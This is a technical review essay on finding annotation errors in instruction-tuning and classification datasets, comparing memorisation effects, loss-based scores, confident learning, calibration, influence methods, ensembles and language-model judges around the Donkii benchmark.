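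During the first stage, a wrong answer has a low probability and is easy to detect. By the end of the second, it no longer stands out if the model has memorised it. Size affected whether this happened. A model with 4 layers and a width of 256 memorised every wrong answer, but one with 8 layers and a width of 128 didn't. A pre-trained model tuned for ten epochs is a very different case, so the order of the stages is more informative here than their length.

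In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse loss detects wrong labels once a model has fitted them. They mostly used image classifiers, and about 40% of the labels in their noisiest human-labelled set were wrong. Once a model had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one only 73–76% of the time, where chance is 50%. Loss separated the labels much better in the model saved after two epochs. A method that looks at which parameters an example's gradient would change, but not by how much, still reached 94–96% on the fully trained model, so that model still contained information about the errors that its loss no longer showed. The method compares each example with the average for every possible label, so it doesn't transfer directly to free-text responses.

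Neither experiment compares pre-trained models of different sizes. The studies that do so mostly measure how well models memorise ordinary training text:

- **GPT-2, 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.** In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), memorisation rose markedly with size when the researchers updated all parameters for five epochs with identical settings.
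- **Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion.** *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the larger models suffered more from overtraining, with a much higher perplexity on test data.
- **Llama and similar models, 1 to 405 billion.** After six passes over a set of documents, models of up to 13 billion parameters could reproduce fewer than 1% of them word for word, according to *Democratizing AI* (2025). Two 70-billion models reproduced 47% and 67%.

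The last result doesn't rule out memorisation in a 3-billion-parameter model, because repeating a whole document exactly is much harder than giving a wrong six-word response a high probability. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also provides a counterexample. After 16 epochs on long worked solutions, its models predicted almost every training token correctly, and the smaller model reached that point faster.

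Learning rates complicate all such comparisons. In one test in *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private information, a model with a billion parameters memorised less than one with 70 million. The larger model's learning rate was ten times lower, so the test compared learning rates as much as sizes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same rate, 0.001, for every size. But larger models often need a lower rate, as they did in the Qwen2.5 experiments, so 0.001 may have been too high for the 3-billion-parameter model.

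### How well memorisation explains the Donkii results

In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' 30-epoch run, a 3-billion-parameter model still got some answers right after seeing only wrong ones. This is weak evidence against memorisation in the scoring runs, because the 30-epoch run used about 7,000 examples in batches of 1,024 and so updated the model only about 200 times. The scoring runs used batches of 60, which gives about 8,000 updates for Alpaca and 70,000 for P3, so a model could easily memorise far more in them, even with fewer epochs.

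The comparison with last-epoch scores also offers only limited reassurance. Using only the last epoch lowered performance only slightly on P3 and Alpaca, but the best model on both was the smallest, which presumably memorised least. The largest drop was on Super-Natural Instructions, where the best model had 770 million parameters. This fits the memorisation explanation, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so it isn't strong evidence.

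Memorisation can't fully explain the effect of model size. Between 770 million and 3 billion parameters, the average precision of minimum probability on P3 rose from 49.4% to 58.6%, while the other three scores fell. The margin ended at 46.0%, below chance. If the largest model had only fitted wrong responses as well as sound ones, all four scores should have moved towards 50%. The drop in average probability is unlikely to be chance variation between runs, because that score's standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.7 points wherever there were several runs.

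Another possibility is that larger models learn the pattern behind the errors and not just the individual examples. Chong and colleagues' results show how this limits a good model's ability to find errors. On the tweets with 5% errors, a pre-trained model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66, compared with 0.30 for a small classifier built on word vectors. On labels chosen by a majority of crowdworkers, where about 20% of the labels disagreed with experts, the pre-trained model reached 0.48 and the small classifier 0.41. The crowd's mistakes were systematic, so a model could learn them from other examples.

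Out-of-sample scoring doesn't help with such errors. If half of the examples in a P3 task have the same kind of flaw, a model trained without one of them is still trained on the others. With T0's faulty template, cross-validation over single examples would leave hundreds of empty responses in the training data, so the held-out ones would look normal. Detecting them this way would require holding out every example made from the template.

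### An experiment to separate the explanations

Testing the memorisation account would require scoring the same marked examples both in-sample and out-of-sample at every model size. Training a separate model for each omitted example would take far too much compute. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an approximation that Feldman and Zhang introduced in 2020. They left out a random 30% of the data, trained a model on the rest, and repeated this many times. Each example is then left out of only some of the runs, so the same runs give both $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$. With ten runs per size, about 3% of the examples would be in the training data every time and so have no $p_{\text{out}}$.

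This procedure needs two changes for Donkii. Donkii's training data contains corrected versions of many flawed examples, so the experiment would have to leave out each flawed example together with its correction. Otherwise the model would have trained on the correct answer to the instruction it was scoring. The experiment should also tune the learning rate separately for each model size, to check whether the 3-billion-parameter model did badly only because of its settings.

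If memorisation is the cause, average precision should fall in-sample as models get larger, but hold steady or rise out-of-sample. If it falls in both, a better explanation would be that large models learn the pattern of the errors or were trained badly. Leaving out whole tasks could distinguish these two explanations, because it removes the pattern from the training data but doesn't fix a bad learning rate.

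A check that takes less compute is to calculate average precision separately for each epoch. If the memorisation account is right, the 3-billion-parameter model should rank errors well at first and get worse with every pass. The first epoch provides out-of-sample scores without extra computation, because the training program already calculates each response's loss just before the model first learns from it. Scores for responses early in that epoch would need some correction, because the model has had less training when it scores them.

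### Small models as scorers for larger ones

People who clean a dataset usually want to train a much larger model on it than any of the four in Donkii, but it would be convenient to score the data with a small one. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how closely small and large models agree. They scored three instruction datasets with LLaMA2-7B and four smaller models, without tuning any of them on the data, so the scores are out-of-sample. The table compares the smaller models' rankings of Alpaca with LLaMA2-7B's. The last column uses IFD, the measure of how little an instruction helps a model predict the response.

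| Scorer | Parameters | Rank correlation of perplexity | Overlap of the top 5% by IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.73 | 28% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.79 | 26% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.80 | 27% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.85 | 38% |

The rankings agree well overall but much less at the top. Although two random selections would share just 5% of their pairs, only 28% of the pairs that GPT-2 selected by IFD were also selected by LLaMA2-7B. A reviewer who can read only a twentieth of the data would therefore probably see quite different pairs depending on the scorer, although the overlap might differ for the highest perplexities. GPT-Neo agreed with LLaMA2-7B better than the slightly bigger GPT-2 XL did, so agreement doesn't depend on size alone.

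The smallest model was still good enough for selecting training data. GPT-2 made the filtering about 20 times faster, and models trained on the 5% of Alpaca it selected beat models trained on the full dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) similarly reports that a 350-million-parameter model could select training data for a 13-billion-parameter one. Both methods keep difficult examples, so their success shows that small and large models give broadly similar difficulty scores, but not which are better for finding errors.

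Later work on pre-training data also supports using small models as scorers, within limits. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), small models selected training text for a 760-million-parameter model, and the benefit shrank only when the small model was trained with a quarter of the large model's compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared whole data mixtures instead of single examples. Small and large models ranked the mixtures almost identically, with correlations above 0.92, when the small models trained at learning rates below 0.0001, but agreed poorly at ordinary rates.

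An untuned model, however large, can't have memorised the wrong responses during tuning, which is an advantage for finding errors. But it also hasn't learned what the dataset's other responses look like, so it may give low probabilities to good answers in an unusual format. Testing untuned models on Donkii could show which effect is stronger, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested only models they had tuned on the data.

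## Why plain scores can beat elaborate statistics

Donkii compares only four scores, all of which take little compute. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose them because similar scores had done well on classification data and were easy to adapt, and they left other kinds of methods to future work. Donkii therefore can't show that simple methods beat elaborate ones in general, and the evidence on that question comes from classification.

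### Confident learning and plain loss

The strongest evidence for plain scores comes from the main experiment in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on one part of a dataset, errors included, then ranked the items in another part by the model's loss on their assigned labels. In a second version, they averaged the probabilities from their three best models before calculating the loss.

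They compared this with confident learning, a well-known method that also starts from out-of-sample probabilities but corrects for a model being more confident about some labels than others. It works in four steps:

1. For each label $j$, calculate a threshold $t_j$, which is the mean probability that the model gives to $j$ on the items labelled $j$.
2. Count an item as probably belonging to $j$ if its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If several labels pass, take the most probable one.
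3. Build a table in which cell $(i, j)$ is the number of items that have label $i$ but probably belong to $j$.
4. Use the table to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, and to pick out or rank the suspicious items.

Suppose a film review is labelled positive and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.7. The threshold for counting the review as probably negative is the average probability the model gives "negative" on reviews with that label. The review meets the threshold if the average is 0.6 but not if it is 0.9. Its plain loss is the same in both cases.

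On IMDB film reviews, plain loss had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.58, while confident learning had 0.24. On Amazon product reviews, plain loss had 0.39 and confident learning had 0.31. These areas cover only the top of each ranking, because Chong and colleagues had crowdworkers check 1,310 film reviews and 1,000 product reviews per method, out of 25,000 each. To estimate recall, they assumed that 5% of all labels were wrong.

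The crowdworkers did not confirm the label for 896 of the 1,310 film reviews that plain loss ranked highest, compared with 541 for confident learning. But for 573 of the 896, no other label won a majority either. Many of those reviews are probably mixed or unclear, so far fewer than 896 are clear labeling mistakes.

The comparison is also unfair to confident learning, which used fastText, a simple classifier built on word vectors, while plain loss used DeBERTa-v3-base. The gap could come entirely from the better model. To separate the effect of the statistic from that of the model, the next table shows results for each statistic with each model on three datasets where every error is known. Two contain tweets with part-of-speech labels, and the third contains sentence pairs. The small classifier here is again a network built on word vectors.

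| Dataset | Small classifier, plain | Small classifier, confident learning | Pre-trained models, plain | Pre-trained models, confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 5% errors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Tweets, crowd labels | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs, 5% errors | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Replacing the model raised the result by 0.07 to 0.45, while adding confident learning changed it by at most 0.03. On a fourth dataset, of legal documents, confident learning lowered the pre-trained models' result from 0.38 to 0.37.

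Confident learning flags only a limited number of items, so the film and product reviews need a different comparison, using lists of equal length. With the pre-trained models, confident learning flagged only 316 film reviews. These were almost exactly the 316 that plain loss ranked highest, and both lists contained 276 errors. On product reviews, the top 381 items from plain loss contained 291 errors, while the top 381 from confident learning contained 260.

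Averaging three models helped a little more than confident learning did. It raised the area by 0.07 on the sentence pairs and by 0.02 or less on every other dataset. Chong and colleagues suggest that label errors cause each model to learn slightly different false patterns, which partly cancel out in the average. They didn't test this directly, but they found that detection varied much more between runs than task accuracy did, even when only the random seed changed.

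### Elaborate methods that failed

Klie and colleagues tested a much wider range of methods and summarized each one by the harmonic mean of its scores over the datasets, which a single bad result can lower a lot. Among the scorers that ran on all nine datasets, the plain out-of-sample probability of the assigned label tied for first, with an average precision of 0.41. The best flagger, with an F1 of 0.49, simply flags every item whose label differs from the model's prediction.

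Several more complicated methods did far worse:

| Method | What it measures | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | How much predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off | 0.08 | The predictions hardly vary |
| Prediction margin | The gap between the two most probable labels | 0.08 | It ignores the assigned label |
| Mean distance | How far an item lies from the average item with the same label | 0.08 | Distances between vectors with many dimensions tend to be similar |
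| Nearest-neighbour entropy | How mixed the labels of similar items are | 0.12 | The same |
| Item response theory | Whether weak models agree with a label more often than strong ones | 0.00 (F1) | It needs many more models |

Klie and colleagues mostly just suggested these reasons, but they checked two of them. Dropout uncertainty reached an average precision of only about 0.2 on artificial data that other methods solved perfectly. Item response theory had worked in earlier research with predictions from more than a hundred models, but Klie and colleagues had predictions from only four to seven. It improved slightly when they gave it more predictions, but a simple vote among the same models still did better.

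Label aggregation, an elaborate method, used the same inputs as dropout uncertainty and did very well, with an F1 of 0.48. It treats each of the varying predictions as a vote, combines the votes with a method for crowdsourced labels, and compares the winner with the label in the dataset. So the predictions contained plenty of information about errors, but dropout uncertainty lost it by measuring how much they varied instead of whether they matched the label.

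Other ensembles also did well. A vote among different kinds of model reached 0.45. Borda count, which adds up an item's positions in several rankings, had the same mean as plain probability (0.41), and Klie and colleagues found it steadier across datasets. However, it requires computing all of those rankings first.

Only one elaborate scorer, the Leitner spotter, had a real advantage over plain scores. It changes training by showing a model difficult items more often, then treats the items that stay difficult as suspicious. It works only for text classification, where its harmonic mean over three datasets was 0.46, compared with 0.42 for confidence (the average over epochs) and 0.36 for plain out-of-sample probability. Most of its lead over plain probability came from one dataset with randomly changed labels. On the dataset with natural errors, it scored 0.31 and plain probability scored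 0.28.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that labels it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident. Since a plain score uses the model's probabilities unadjusted, correcting them first might improve the score.

Klie and colleagues tested calibration with four detection methods on three kinds of task. It significantly improved only two of the twelve combinations, confident learning on text classification (p = 0.021) and plain probability on spans (p = 0.003). They didn't correct for running twelve tests, and only the result for spans would remain significant after a standard correction. For that combination, calibration raised average precision by up to 8 percentage points.

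Results were more favourable in a later experiment, where calibration significantly improved all four detectors tested. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) used 19 datasets of text or tables whose labels came from simple rules, such as calling a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant". Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. The detectors, which included plain loss, the area under the margin and mean out-of-sample confidence, all used linear classifiers. For each detector, the researchers removed the least trusted items, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data.

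Calibration seems to help by treating rare and common labels more evenly. Without it, the detectors removed items with rare labels faster than others, because the classifiers were less confident about them. In a collection of text messages, 90% of them legitimate, the five items ranked most suspicious before calibration were all labelled spam, and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top five included spam that the rules had labelled legitimate.

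A short calculation shows why calibration can hardly do anything else when there are only two labels. Let $s$ be the log-odds of an item's assigned label, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Platt scaling, one of the two calibration methods in the study, replaces $s$ with

$$a s + b \ \text{ for items with one label,} \qquad a s - b \ \text{ for items with the other,}$$

where $a$ is positive. Within each label the order stays the same, and only the way the two groups interleave can change. Fifteen of the 19 datasets have two labels. For plain loss on those, calibration can't separate a wrong positive review from a difficult positive review any better than before.

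The improvement from calibration also depends on clean labels, which a plain score doesn't use. Chibane and colleagues found that a few dozen were enough to help. But when the calibration labels contained the same kinds of error as the training data, calibration worsened results about as often as it improved them. They still call it consistently beneficial, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

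Responses to instructions don't have rare and common labels, but differences between tasks could cause a similar problem. If correct answers to one task are generally less probable than correct answers to another, the top of the error ranking will be full of examples from the first task. Subtracting each task's average score might help in P3 or Super-Natural Instructions, but it would hide errors from a faulty template that affects a whole task. The Donkii results include neither this adjustment nor calibration of token probabilities.

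### Gradients and influence

A 2026 study by Li and colleagues on finding wrong labels in a trained model gives the best recent evidence for a more elaborate score. Their label-swap method uses an example's gradient, which describes how each parameter should change to reduce the loss on that example. They take the gradient's absolute values and divide by their sum, which leaves only the pattern of changes, and average these patterns for each label. They relabel each example with the other label whose average is most similar to the example's pattern, and flag the example if it fits better under the new label.

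When a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", its gradient combines the features of a cat with the error signal for "dog", so its pattern matches neither the typical cat nor the typical dog. Relabelling the photograph as a cat makes the pattern match the typical cat. If the model memorises the wrong label, the gradient gets smaller but mostly keeps its pattern.

In all 22 image settings and all nine text settings, the method beat every other score that uses only the finished model. But plain loss from earlier in training did just as well. The table shows how often a wrong label looked more suspicious than a correct one (chance is 50%), averaged over the eight image settings for which the paper compares both stages.

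| Score | After 40 epochs | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 81.0% | 97.3% |
| Label-swap | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Plain loss after two epochs was better than the label-swap score after forty. A plain score also did well on data the model hadn't been trained on. For a comparison with confident learning, Li and colleagues trained four further models, each on three quarters of the data, and ranked the remaining quarter by the probability of the assigned label. This is a plain score, because confident learning's table of labels affects only which items it flags. The plain score's mean over 11 settings was 96.9%, compared with 95.8% for the label-swap score on the finished model, but the difference wasn't significant.

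On these images, the choice of statistic mattered less than whether the model had already memorised the errors. This is encouraging for the Donkii scores, which include early epochs. Plain loss from a finished model did even worse in the nine text settings, where roughly 40% of the labels were wrong. It averaged 56.4%, against 72.3% for the label-swap score.

The label-swap score also had a clear advantage when errors followed a pattern. In an image dataset with 100 classes, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each class to the label of one similar class. The label-swap score was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for out-of-sample probability and 59.0% for the finished model's loss. Many errors in instruction data also follow a pattern, such as those caused by a faulty template, so a better statistic would be most useful in cases like this.

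Self-influence is another score based on gradients. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* recommends it over simpler measures such as the size of the loss, but the paper's mislabelling experiment reports results only for self-influence. Li and colleagues tested self-influence and plain loss on the same models. Self-influence averaged 82.7% and plain loss 83.8% over the 22 image settings, compared with 55.6% and 56.4% on text.

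The similarity is easy to explain for the last layer of a classifier. In its simplest form, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient. If $h$ is the vector that enters the last layer and $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$, the part of the gradient that belongs to this layer has the squared length

$$\lVert h \rVert^2 \Bigl( (1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2 \Bigr).$$

The expression in the large brackets is always between $(1 - p_y)^2$ and $2(1 - p_y)^2$, so the probability of the assigned label determines it to within a factor of two. It shrinks to zero as the model memorises that label. The rest of the formula is the length of $h$, which has no obvious connection with errors. Full influence functions also account for the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters, so they can differ more from the loss.

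Adding up self-influence over saved checkpoints, a method called TracIn, helps. It reached 76.0% on the nine text settings, higher than any score from the finished model. On the eight image settings in the table, it averaged 94.0%, still below plain loss at epoch 2. Much of its advantage probably comes from the early checkpoints.

Refining the influence estimate seems to matter less. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compared several ways of estimating influence on two small image sets, each with 1,000 examples and 10% of the labels changed at random. The paper's new method performed best, but the paper describes all the results as similar.

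A related approach measures how a training example affects the loss on separate validation examples, which must be known to be good. A wrong label should increase this loss. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) uses this approach alongside self-influence. *For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the approach doesn't require gradients through the whole network. Its score multiplies the similarity of two examples' final hidden states by the similarity of their token-level prediction errors, both of which come from one run of the model.

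In one test with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, For-Value perfectly separated training examples of the same type as a given example from the rest. Its AUC was 1.000, compared with 0.981 and 0.993 for two methods that use gradients. Deng and colleagues also report that For-Value matches or beats those methods at finding wrong labels, but that test used pictures of cats and dogs with half the labels reversed. Nobody has yet compared For-Value with average probability on flawed instruction data.

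### Ensembling and human corrections

The clearest counter-evidence comes from ActiveAED, Weber and Plank's method, which combines rounds of human correction with an ensemble. On seven of eight datasets, it beat every plain score they tested.

The ensemble consists of ten models. The data is split into ten parts, and each model is trained without a different part, so every item has nine margins from models that trained on it and one from a model that didn't. The item's score is the mean of two numbers, the average of the nine margins and the single out-of-sample margin, which therefore counts for half. A person corrects the 50 most suspicious items, and the process repeats with ten new models, for up to 40 rounds. In the experiments, a program replaced the person and looked up the correct labels.

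The table shows average precision in percent. The first column of results reports the best of four plain scores on each dataset. This slightly favours the plain scores, because nobody could know in advance which one would do best.

| Dataset | Best plain score | Ensemble alone | Ensemble with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel enquiries) | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 31.6 | 36.0 | 36.6 |
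| SST (film reviews) | 47.1 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| GUM (parts of speech) | 99.5 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names) | 30.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 |
| Companies (details in user requests) | 97.5 | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| Flights (details in user requests) | 80.9 | 80.3 | 86.6 |
| Forex (details in user requests) | 84.2 | 85.5 | 89.7 |

The ensemble alone beat the best plain score on six datasets, with margins of 4 to 6 points on the two sets of film reviews. Corrections added 4 to 6 points on Flights and Forex, but less than 2 everywhere else. Ensembling should also be possible for instruction data, since it only requires several training runs and a way to average their scores.

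A plain score can also benefit from the corrections. When Weber and Plank used ordinary confidence in the same loop without the ensemble, its average precision on Flights rose by 6.9 points to about 86.1%, almost as high as the full method's 86.6%. The gain there came from the corrected labels, and the elaborate statistic added very little.

The improvement would require 400 training runs, from forty rounds with ten models each, while confidence needs one. Running 400 is feasible for DistilRoBERTa, the small model in these experiments, but hardly for a language model with billions of parameters. The simulation also leaves out the mistakes a person would make when correcting annotations.

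### Explanations for the lead of average probability

Plain scores may succeed because a pre-trained model already contains most of the information needed to recognise an error. The comparison by Chong and colleagues supports this for classification, where a better model helped far more than a better statistic. This explanation is untested for instruction data, and the larger T5 models in Donkii didn't consistently rank errors better. Even if true, it can only explain why a plain score may be good enough, not why average probability beat the other three measures in Donkii, because all four used the same models.

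Another possible reason is that elaborate corrections often depend on labels, which free text lacks. Confident learning needs a threshold for each label, and the label-swap method needs an average gradient pattern for each label. Treating every token in the vocabulary as a label would leave nearly every cell in confident learning's table empty. T5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the table would have around a billion cells, but all the responses in Donkii's version of Super-Natural Instructions contain only about 620,000 words.

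The lack of labels is a good reason to expect difficulties with these methods, but nobody has shown that they would fail. Many tasks in P3 and Super-Natural Instructions have only a few possible answers, so confident learning could treat whole answers as labels within such a task. For now, the lack of labels explains why the comparison omits these methods better than it explains any of the results.

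Average probability and perplexity may perform differently because a very improbable token affects perplexity far more than it affects the average. Correct responses also contain unusual names and numbers, so a score that reacts strongly to one token should produce more false alarms. The ranking on P3 fits this explanation, with average probability first, perplexity second, and minimum probability, which depends on a single token, last. On Alpaca, where responses are longer and each token has less effect on perplexity, perplexity was slightly ahead.

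Weber and Plank's results provide a partial test. The margin between probabilities, which are bounded, did better than the margin between logits, which are unbounded, on seven of the eight datasets, and led by 14.5 points on Forex. The two film-review datasets are more informative because averaging over epochs is the only thing that separates the two versions there. Probabilities led by 7.5 points on SST, which is well beyond the variation between runs, and by 2.6 on IMDb, which is not. So a bounded score can do better when averaged over epochs, but it is still a conjecture that the same holds for averaging over tokens.

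Someone with the recorded token probabilities could test this with little computation by raising every value below 0.01 to 0.01 and recalculating perplexity. If rare tokens are the problem, most of the gap between perplexity and average probability on P3 should disappear. Replacing each epoch's perplexity with its inverse before averaging would test the effect of epochs separately.

On P3 the margin did far worse than average probability. Rare tokens can't explain this, because the margin also limits the effect of any single token. The two formulas differ only in the margin's rival term, the mean probability of the strongest rivals, so that term must be responsible. Why the term hurts the results so much is less certain.

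In classification, the rival term does little harm. The margin on probabilities scored within 0.8 points of confidence on all eight of Weber and Plank's datasets. The two methods must tie on IMDb and SST, which have only two labels, but they were also close on the others. A classifier usually puts most of its probability on one or two labels, so a low probability for the assigned label almost always means a strong rival.

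In free text, the probability can be spread over thousands of tokens, which can make margins misleading. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Yes", and the model gives it 0.55 and "No" 0.45. The margin, which is the rival's probability minus the given answer's, is −0.10. Now suppose a response that belongs to a different question has an average probability of 0.20, and the strongest rivals average only 0.05 because many continuations are possible. Its margin is −0.15, so the correct "Yes" looks more suspicious. Average probability correctly ranks the mismatched response as more suspicious.

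If this happens often, the rival term systematically makes wrong responses look better rather than just adding noise, because the model is unsure what should come next and no rival is strong. That would fit the results on Super-Natural Instructions, where the margin was below chance at every model size, although those results depend on only 17 flawed tasks. Ranking the marked examples by the strength of the rivals alone would show whether the effect is systematic. Average precision would be clearly below chance if it is, and near chance if the rival term only adds noise.

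## Scores compared with models that read and judge the example

A more direct way to find annotation errors is to show a capable language model, called a judge, the instruction and the response and ask whether the response is right. Judges are now the standard way to evaluate model outputs, and developers also use them to filter training data. Average probability is therefore only worth using if it costs much less than a judge or finds errors that a judge misses.

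### What a judge can see

Both methods can be written as token probabilities, but of different tokens. Average probability uses the tokens of the response $y$ itself. A judge reads the instruction $x$, the response $y$ and a question $q$, such as "Is this response correct?", and the relevant quantity is

$$\Pr(\text{"no"} \mid x, y, q).$$

The judge reads the whole response before giving a verdict, and it can write out its reasoning first. For the Alpaca item with the wrong mean, it can divide 34 by 5 and find that the answer should be 6.8. It can accept a good short story even if it would have assigned those words a tiny probability. It can also flag stray text in the input, which average probability detected no better than chance on Alpaca.

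Whoever writes the judge's prompt decides what counts as an error, for instance by mentioning that the model to be trained can open web pages. With a probability score, the rest of the data determines what counts as an error, which is sometimes an advantage. When the dataset labels similar cases differently, a judge that reads one example at a time can't detect the inconsistency, but a model tuned on the dataset has at least learned the more common label.

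### Where the two methods nearly coincide

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used judges in a way that closely resembles a probability score. In its four main datasets, each example is labelled 0 or 1 according to whether one text is factually consistent with another. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 each judged 160 examples per dataset, using four differently worded prompts. The researchers averaged each answer's probability and flagged an example when the averages favoured the opposite label.

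With two labels, the probability of the other label is $1 - p(y \mid x)$, so sorting the flagged examples by that probability is the same as ranking one-token responses by average probability. Unlike in Donkii, the models had not been tuned on the data, and the average is over prompts and models instead of epochs.

Two of the researchers then relabelled the disputed examples without seeing the original label or the models' answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two columns.

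| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Slightly under half of all the disagreements were errors in the data, but the share rose to more than two thirds when the models gave the other label a probability above 95%. Verdicts without probabilities would not have shown this difference. The error rates may be too low, since nobody rechecked labels that the models agreed with.

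Nahum and colleagues also used the flags to clean training data for a small classifier. Removing or reversing the labels that the models most confidently rejected improved the classifier by up to 4%, while doing the same to random examples didn't help. None of this applies directly to long responses, which have no single alternative label whose probability one could look up.

### Direct comparisons

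No published test seems to compare a judge with average probability on instruction data with marked errors, though running a judge on Donkii's 319 marked Alpaca examples would be easy. The closest comparison uses VariErr, a set of 500 language-inference items whose four annotators later reviewed their own labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how well each annotator's explanation supported its label, then ranked the labels by those ratings.

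| Scorer | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Mean probability over training | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 |
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |

GPT-4 found errors clearly better than the probabilities did, and GPT-3.5 did worse than both. The comparison favours the GPT models because they read the explanations, while DistilRoBERTa, the very small model that produced the probabilities, didn't. The table therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 did better because it judged the examples or because it was a much better model with more to read.

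GPT-4's ratings correlated with human judgments but hardly at all with the scores from training, so the two methods seem to measure different things. Mean probability broke ties in the annotators' votes better than GPT-4 did, with an average precision of 50.4 against 47.4.

In EVADE, Zuo and colleagues also had language models write the explanations. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 26.8 when it saw explanations from four models at once. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 13.6 and 16.4, which is about chance.

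The fine-tuning results look better for the judges. When Zuo and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict the crowdworkers' votes, its F1 was 0.625 with all the original labels, 0.613 after removing labels that the annotators had taken back, and 0.629 to 0.676 after removing those that a language model rejected.

Finding errors probably did not cause this gain. One of the 7-billion-parameter judges scored 14.5 at ranking the annotators' errors, no better than chance, yet removing the labels it rejected gave the second-best F1 for RoBERTa and the best for BERT, the other model tested. Removing those labels also moved the predictions further from the crowd's distribution of votes. Removing labels of any kind may push a model towards one answer per item, which can raise F1 even when the removed labels were reasonable.

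*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) uses instruction data with artificial errors in 20% of the responses. Its method has a model answer each instruction several times, checks whether those answers agree in meaning with the response in the dataset, and combines this with the model's stated certainty that the response is good. The agreement check gives a rough estimate of how probable the response's meaning is, however it is worded. This avoids a basic weakness of token probabilities, which depend on the exact wording.

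They compared their score with grades from 1 to 5 given by GPT-3.5. In their example, GPT-3.5 gave a 4 to both a wrong answer and the correct answer to the same question, while their score separated the two. Training on the better-scoring half of the data raised accuracy in five of six cases, for example from 64.5% to 81.5% for GPT-3.5 on reading comprehension. They didn't test perplexity or average probability.

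### An agent that tests the answer

Some errors can't be found by reading alone. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked examples that pair a question about a database with the SQL query that should answer it. Their judge was an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model. It wrote test queries, ran them on the database, examined the results and wrote a report. When the agent reported an error or an ambiguity, experts checked the report.

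In one database, the annotators had marked a column as not useful, and their queries ignored it. The column distinguishes schools from school districts, so several queries about schools also counted districts. A probability score would likely miss this error, because the queries lack a condition but every token in them looks normal.

| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Examples checked | 498 | 121 |
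| Flagged by the agent | 274 | 79 |
| Confirmed by experts | 228 (83%) | 70 (89%) |
| All errors found | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

The last row includes errors that the experts found by looking for similar cases and, for BIRD, errors from an earlier audit by another team. The agent had found 138 of that team's 161 errors, which is the best available estimate of its recall.

The agent's precision of 83% is only 30 percentage points higher than the 53% expected from flagging BIRD examples at random. The agent also flagged 46 of the 235 examples (about 20%) in which nobody found an error. In a dataset with few errors, this rate would produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

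### Failures of judges

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) collected 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 that experts had checked for errors. As judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3 found few of the errors, small changes to the prompt affected their results, and their explanations were unreliable. Current models are much stronger, so the low recall is mainly of historical interest, but a judge can still give a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict.

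Judges can also report errors that don't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. These critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", most of which was not code. They also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

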